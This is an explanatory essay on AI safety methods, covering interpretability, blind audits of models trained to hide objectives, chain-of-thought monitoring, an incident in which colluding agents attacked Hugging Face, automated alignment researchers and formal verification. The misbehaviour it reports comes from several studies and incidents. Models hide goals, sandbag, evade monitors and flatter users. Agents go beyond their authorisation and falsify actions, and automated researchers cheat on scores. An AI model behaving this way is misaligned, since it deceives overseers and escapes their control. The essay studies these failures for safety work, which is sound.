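Gurnee and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's models, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. At one point, "orange" was the top word in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the top word changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" across successive layers. Neither task appeared in the copied sentence.

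They then tested whether these words affect what the model reports. When they told the model to think of a sport and name it, and swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". In a broader test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from such word directions and a remainder. The word part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance (how much the numbers vary). Swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

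The word part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance across whole activations. But when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, the models struggled with complex reasoning, although they still wrote fluently. The models also use information that the method doesn't show. When a passage called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" didn't appear among the top words unless the researchers had asked about the part of speech. So a developer can't conclude that a model isn't using an idea because the word for it is absent. The method also only finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

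It may still be useful for checking safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared while a model was taking a test, and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not shown before. Anthropic had reported a similar effect in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the tests it ran before release. This matters for Karnofsky's loop because good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

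### Audits by people who don't know the fault

In the examples so far, the researchers mostly knew what they were looking for. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group has to find out what the fault is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

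The result shows that access matters, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed. The training data included documents describing the biases, so a team could find the answer by searching the data. Developers also have their own training data, but it may not include a document describing a fault that arose by accident.

For a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than human teams, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was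 right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and none of them used the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, for instance by starting the target model's answer or having the target model write the user's side of the conversation. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models' answers often included false admissions of faults.

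SAEs did help in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, because the features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. But with each of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers to the tests. There, the SAE found features for the format of programming problems, and the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

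The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and a skilled person might learn more from the internals. But ten guesses is generous, and behaviours that researchers plant with narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop on their own. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how well a real audit would do, and the comparison between tools is more informative.

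Prompting is not always enough. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind audit of models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors could not identify these models with access to their outputs alone.

### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already become less hopeful about SAEs. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. They compared the SAEs with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, using weights learned from labelled examples. The SAEs did worse than the probes, even though probes require much less compute, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

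In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results. SAEs had looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods worked about as well. The researchers did not rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks.

Developers can train a probe only for something they have thought of and have examples of. An SAE produces its list of features without a specified target, so it may still help developers discover unknown faults even though it is worse than a probe at detecting harmful prompts. *AuditBench* tests the discovery of unknown faults more directly, and its results for SAEs are not much better.

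Late in 2025, the DeepMind team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks that stand in for them. It recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and inventing new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, drew on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. In that work, adding a fixed direction to the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

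Nanda had said in an interview that year that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" (*Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). He didn't expect interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want. A more realistic aim, in Wiblin's summary of the interview, was to identify 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses 90 per cent of the time, and to cover the gaps with other techniques. That would catch many ordinary faults but could miss a rare and serious one.

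A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have struggled under a rule that every project must show its value early. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises judging tools by whether they improve a chosen measure. Both objections have some merit for unknown faults, since nobody can write a test for a fault they haven't imagined. But a team that studies a model's internals without a test may spend years on features that don't help anyone.

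### Whether the written reasoning is the real reason

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a list of features because it is already in words. However, it isn't necessarily faithful, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text and nothing ensures that it includes everything that affected the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Those models are now old, and the figures may not apply to current ones.

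An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor, meaning a person or program that watches for misbehaviour. A model may be able to use a hint without mentioning it, but may need to write out a complicated plan in order to carry it out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, treats monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

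When Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. The trade outlet Forkast reports control scores of 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks.

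OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and considered Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, fewer flags could reflect better behaviour, fewer clues in the chain of thought, or both. The monitors also have access to the model's actions, which are harder to disguise.

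Future model designs could make this worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work before writing anything. Safety experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until no step of the reasoning was readable, though they were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond the chain of thought. Tools for reading internals are the obvious candidates, but in *AuditBench* they did worst on the models best trained to conceal their behaviour.

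### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how little a developer may know about a model at release. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

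OpenAI had tested the model on standard sets of questions and in A/B tests with a small number of users. The results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

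By 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible and resembles what Sculley and colleagues had written about changing anything in a machine-learning system. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

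OpenAI failed to predict the behaviour and had only a likely cause, but it corrected the fault within days by restoring the old version. Karnofsky could fairly cite this as the loop working. However, the public had already used the model by then, and the correction worked because the harm was visible and the old version was still available.

### Reconstructing an incident from messages

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation, found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

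The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with the full chains of thought. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them work out the order of events and how the agents divided the work. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing answers. The chains of thought also showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

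This is probably the best public example of written reasoning helping people understand a serious failure. The commands alone would have shown what the agents did, but much less about why. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

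Sol also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR estimated that its records covered only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all in small and obvious tests. METR was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

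The investigation didn't try to establish why training had produced models that behaved this way. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, but examining that training was outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

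OpenAI built a new test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it was authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, Sol did this 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the comparison leaves out the internal research model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents in the incident, and it doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

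### Fixing failures by searching for what works

Language models can now search for such fixes themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

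1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for trying it, before it has seen any results.
3. Monitors check that the code follows the rules and does what the paper describes.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety tests, checks that its general abilities haven't fallen, and posts the result for the other agents.

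The new model's score on each test is the share it closes of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The program combines these scores with a geometric mean, so an agent can't succeed by improving on only one test. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.4 on another gets a combined score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, but a method that makes no progress on one of them gets 0.

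The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82 per cent for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods did better than proposals from 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a direct comparison, because those researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents could try about 150 methods for each failure.

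To make these fixes, the agents had to know the literature, choose suitable data and design a training objective, but they didn't have to understand what the small models were computing. A person can read the agents' papers to learn what each method does and why its author thought it might work. But the agents wrote the papers before seeing the results, so a reader can't learn from them why a method succeeded. The agents chose between methods mostly by score, as the Netflix Prize teams did, and the methods became more complicated as the search went on.

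Searching by score also encourages cheating. Monitors found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation gave it a higher score. In others, it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported as the best involved cheating, but Chen and colleagues warned that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

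The approach may also work on much larger models. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Both figures come from the same kind of automated audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results, so they may overstate how well the fix would work elsewhere.

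Someone has to identify a failure and build a test for it before the agents can start. Research benchmarks for sycophancy existed when OpenAI was preparing the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI didn't include one in its release process. An automated researcher working only from the tests in that process would have had no sycophancy score to improve.

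## Proving properties before a system runs

A test shows only how a program behaved on the inputs tried. With a formal proof, developers can cover every possible input by reasoning about the program's instructions instead of running them. Programmers call this formal verification when a machine checks the proof.

Suppose a program takes two numbers, a and b, and returns a if a ≥ b and b otherwise. To prove that it finds the larger number, a programmer needs three things:

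- a specification, such as "the result is at least a and at least b"
- a model of the program and its surroundings, which sets out what each instruction does and what the programmer may assume about the computer
- a checker, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from agreed rules.

The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is at least as large as both numbers. Otherwise b is larger, and the program returns b. These two cases cover every pair of numbers. For 64-bit numbers there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, far too many to test.

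A proof can be valid even if the specification is wrong. For example, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store also meets the specification above, so the programmer has to add that the result must be a or b. The proof's model of the computer can also be wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, adding two numbers and halving the total gives their average. But if the computer stores each number in 8 bits, the largest it can hold is 255, so 200 + 100 wraps round to 44 and the average comes out as 22 instead of 150.

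### Ciphers and shuttle software

A commenter in the 2012 thread cited cryptographic libraries as an example of software that people prove before they run it. Another replied that a cipher can be insecure even after a hundred researchers have checked its proof. The proof may assume exact arithmetic or a reliable source of random numbers. It may also leave out how long the computer takes and the heat and radio waves it gives off, all of which can reveal the secret key.

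Timing is the easiest of these to see. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. A programmer could prove that it accepts only the right password. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is correct, so an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the letters in order. That takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, compared with up to 209 billion for someone trying every password.

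Developers can include timing in the specification. Researchers have built cryptographic libraries with proofs that secret values never affect which instructions run or which memory the program reads, and Mozilla began using code from one of them in Firefox in 2017. Those proofs don't cover secrets leaking through the heat or radio waves a computer gives off.

The commenter's other example, the space shuttle's navigation software, doesn't really fit, because its developers never proved it correct. A team at IBM inspected the code, tested it in simulators, and traced errors back to the step in their process that had let them through. Another company wrote a separate backup program in case the main one failed. In the 1990s NASA researchers tried formal methods on some changes to the software's requirements, but the trial covered only small parts of the software. The shuttle is better evidence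 for an unusually careful version of Karnofsky's loop than for proof.

### What it took to prove a kernel correct

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires.

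1. The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that is easier to reason about than C. They ran it on simulated hardware to try out the design.
2. Software translated the prototype into a detailed specification for Isabelle, a proof assistant, which checks proofs that people write with its help. The team also wrote a shorter, abstract specification of what each operation must do, without the details of how.
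3. Programmers rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast.
4. The team proved that the C program does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does.

If the team's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or enter an infinite loop, and an attacker can't compromise it by sending malformed requests. Engineers can also predict its behaviour from the abstract specification better than they could with any debugger. The specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation.

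The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof is 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

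Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for other processors had found 16 defects. The proof found another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos or misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. In one place, the code checked for the wrong value when testing whether any hardware device needed attention. This is strong evidence that ordinary use misses many defects, although a team that had put 20 person-years into testing would also have found more than 16.

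Changing a proved program takes a lot of work. Most of the proof concerns invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that the links in a list point back to the right items. There are more than 150, and new code must preserve all of them. A simple operation that combined existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. A large set of features, including interrupts, took several months to build and then 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove. Karnofsky's loop needs many rounds of changes, and developers can't make many when each takes that long to prove. The seL4 team avoided some of this work by first running and revising the prototype, which was easier to change, so even this project ran code before proving everything.

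Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic could say the proof only shows that the kernel has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They also assumed that the hardware, start-up code, assembly code and compiler were correct. A compiler translates C into instructions that the processor can run, so a compiler mistake could mean that the proof does not hold for the running kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later addressed the assumption about the compiler in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, which reports a proof that the kernel's machine code matches the meaning of the C. The paper also reports a proof that the kernel enforces its access rules.

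### Where verified software still fails

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed that the worry about compilers was justified. Their program, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares the outputs. If one compiler's output differs from the others, that compiler is probably at fault.

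"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One version of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, compiled a short function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Csmith found six translation errors in an unproved part. It also found two cases in which CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. CompCert's model of the processor had left out that limit, so the proof couldn't catch the problem. But CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors that were common in every other compiler. After the main developer extended the proof, Yang and colleagues tested the early 2011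 version for six years of processor time and found no mistranslations.

I find this more convincing than the proof alone, because the tests didn't share the proof's assumptions. But the tests were also limited. For example, Csmith's programs contained no text strings or decimal arithmetic, so the results provide little evidence about how CompCert handled those.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right, since messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. The researchers found 16 bugs:

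| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

The researchers had searched for more than eight months and had specifically looked for protocol faults. They found many such faults in the records of mature, unverified systems. The comparison with verified systems slightly favors proof, because mature systems have had many more users to report bugs.

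Most of the 11 bugs came from false assumptions about the system's environment. One server was written as if a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Another was written as if the network would never deliver a message twice. A duplicate message could cause an old value to overwrite a newer one, and a user could see the reply to a request while the request itself seemed to be missing. The bugs in the tools were more worrying in principle, since two of them could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

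The connecting code, specifications and scripts usually came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what each proof assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built tests for just those parts, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Sixteen bugs in three prototypes is a small sample, but CompCert's faults were in similar places. It seems sensible for developers to prove the difficult core and concentrate their testing on the parts around it.

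### Bounds for a neural network

Developers can also prove properties of a trained neural network, since it is only arithmetic. They usually try to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input won't change the network's answer.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. The network computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and answers "yes" if h₁ − h₂ is above 0. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the calculation.

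1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. h₁ lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.
3. h₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
4. h₁ − h₂ is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so the answer is always "yes".

These steps prove the result for infinitely many inputs at once, but the bound is looser than it needs to be. It combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.9, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 1.1, and x₁ can't be both. The true minimum is 0.8. If the inputs may change by up to 0.3, the interval method gives a minimum of −0.2 and fails to prove that the answer is always "yes", although it is, because the true minimum is 0.4.

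In a deep network this slack grows from layer to layer. Better verifiers track how the values depend on one another, or split the problem into cases according to which max(0, …) steps return zero. Thirty such steps can produce over a billion cases. The best tools can verify some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but large language models have hundreds of billions.

Robustness proofs are limited in what they show as well as in scale. A typical one shows that very slight changes to the pixels of one photograph won't change the label a network gives it. It doesn't show that the label is right, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a wolf, so a network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them could still pass.

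### How understanding a model shortens the proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how accurate a model is across all its possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. This task has an exact specification and only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input, which gives the true accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

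The researchers then found that each model gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and copies the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers also used the structure of the calculation to prove that a model must get a sequence right if it gets a set of simpler ones right. For 5, 9, 2, 7, the simpler sequences also end in 7 and have 9 as their largest number, but they contain at most one other value, either 5 or 2.

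A proof based on these simpler sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the model on every possible input, and guarantees at least 95.3 per cent accuracy. Shorter proofs, which use more details of the mechanism, take about 2²¹ operations but guarantee only 70.2 per cent. Removing one technique that relies on knowing which parts of the calculation barely vary lowered that guarantee to 34.9 per cent.

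Someone who has inspected a model and understands it can write a shorter proof about it, and the proof is a demanding test of their explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing explanations. Among proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation tends to give a tighter guarantee, even if a less faithful one sounds more persuasive. The guarantee also covers the whole range of inputs, whereas circuit tracing explains one prompt at a time.

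This is hard to do with bigger models because of the slack seen in the interval example. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the proof had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way, so its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. The models they studied had a single layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have, and the proofs revealed nothing strikingly new about how those models worked.

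### Guarantees about the outside world

A proof that a model returns the largest of four numbers concerns only its output. People worried about powerful AI also want guarantees about what happens after someone acts on the output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

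They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Relying on tests also means assuming that the system will face similar conditions in use, which is the weakness Yudkowsky identified in step D of Karnofsky's loop.

The proposal resembles Karnofsky's in one respect. The verifier can check an individual output, so people don't need to understand the AI that produced it. A program could propose a plan, as his Google Maps AGI would, but a proof would replace the person reading the display. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the proposal, had made a similar case in 2023. They argued that finding a proof can be extremely hard but checking one is easy, and that even a superintelligent machine can't prove something false to a sound checker. People could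 therefore let an AI they don't trust find the proof. The British research agency ARIA backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would check what other AI systems propose to do.

A proof about the world is only as reliable as the model of the world it relies on. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that some proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes using AI to write verified software but doesn't see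 it as a substitute for AI safety work.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about complexity and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can weaken quickly. If ε is 1 in 1,000, it falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps.

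They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need one. I don't think this quite works. An attacker needs to predict the course of one plan, but a safety proof has to cover every way that things might go wrong. The AI's world model might also be a mass of learned numbers that no person could audit.

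The best reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is their last, that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that experts can challenge them. The assumptions can still be false, and the paper acknowledges that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

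People are especially hard to model. One suggestion in the proposal is to list a range of things a person might do and require the AI's plan to be safe for all of them. As with interval arithmetic, a wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but harder to achieve. For example, a driverless car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did could probably never drive.

Someone also has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on a vast number of facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky had offered to take any attempted specification, ask for its vague parts to be stated mathematically, and show a neutral judge how the result would go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest substitutes that are easier to define in particular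 settings, such as a limit on how dangerous a newly designed molecule could be to people. Engineers already write useful specifications like this for drones, robots and medical devices, but a general assistant has no such narrow job to specify.

### Proofs written by machines

Dickson's critics can reasonably say that much of the discouraging record dates from when people wrote proofs by hand. Omohundro accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulties, but he expected AI to make proofs and verified software widely available.

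Language models are well suited to writing proofs because nobody has to take the results on trust. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and the checker will reject any attempts that fail. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad this way, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

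In tests of verified programming, too, researchers often supply a formal specification, and a language model writes the program and the proof. In a large test from 2025, models succeeded much more often in Dafny, a language whose automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps, than in Lean, where they had to supply more of the steps themselves.

Writing proofs, which took up most of the work on seL4, now takes less labour. If models can also repair a proof after each change to the program, developers could refine verified software almost as freely as ordinary software. This would remove much of the conflict with Karnofsky's loop. The benefit is less certain for large neural networks, because the difficulty in Gross and colleagues' work was finding any short proof with a useful guarantee.

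The effort needed to decide what to prove has fallen much less. A language model can draft a specification, but a checker can't verify that it matches what people want. Suppose a model drafts both the specification and the program for finding the larger of two numbers. It might leave out the requirement that the result be one of the two, and then a program that always returns the same huge number could pass. People still have to check the assumptions about networks, hardware and users, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs they reported.

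A proof checker needs more scrutiny when a machine is searching for any proof the checker will accept. People writing proofs by hand might never encounter a fault like the ones Fonseca and colleagues found in verification tools. Automated researchers sometimes cheated to raise their scores on safety tests, and a program that attempts a proof thousands of times could exploit a fault in the checker without anyone intending it to.

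## When inspected suggestions become automatic actions

A developer who has read a thousand of a program's plans and found nothing wrong still has to decide whether to let the program carry out the next one itself. This decision comes at step D of Karnofsky's loop, where developers who are confident in the system may automate more of the work. He did not say how many good plans would justify that confidence.

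### What a clean record is worth

Suppose each plan has the same chance p of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that n plans in a row are all safe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a program has produced n plans and all were safe, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 safe plans the bound is 0.3 per cent, so a program that then carried out 10,000 plans a day could average 30 failures a day and still be consistent with its record. A bound of one in a million needs about three million safe plans, which would take one person 125 working years to read at five minutes each.

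This is a cautious limit rather than a best guess. Yudkowsky's lower figure for his barrel, under 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 good draws, comes from treating every failure rate as equally likely before the draws and averaging over those that remain. But developers also change the program when they find a fault. The earlier plans then came from a different program, so developers should strictly start counting again.

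Aircraft engineers had already faced this problem. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish whether life-critical software is reliable enough. A common target for airliners is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule above, confirming that would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand.

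Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. But confirming that independence would take about as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly. The same problem applies when one language model checks another's plans, especially if the two have similar training.

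Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if people know only that a system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about one half. For example, a system that has run safely for a year has about an even chance of running safely for another.

### When the next plan is different

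The 3/n rule also assumes that the plans are independent and that the inspectors notice every dangerous one. If the 1,000 plans are slight variations on 10 requests, they may provide little more information than 10 independent trials, which would raise the upper bound from 0.3 per cent to about 26 per cent.

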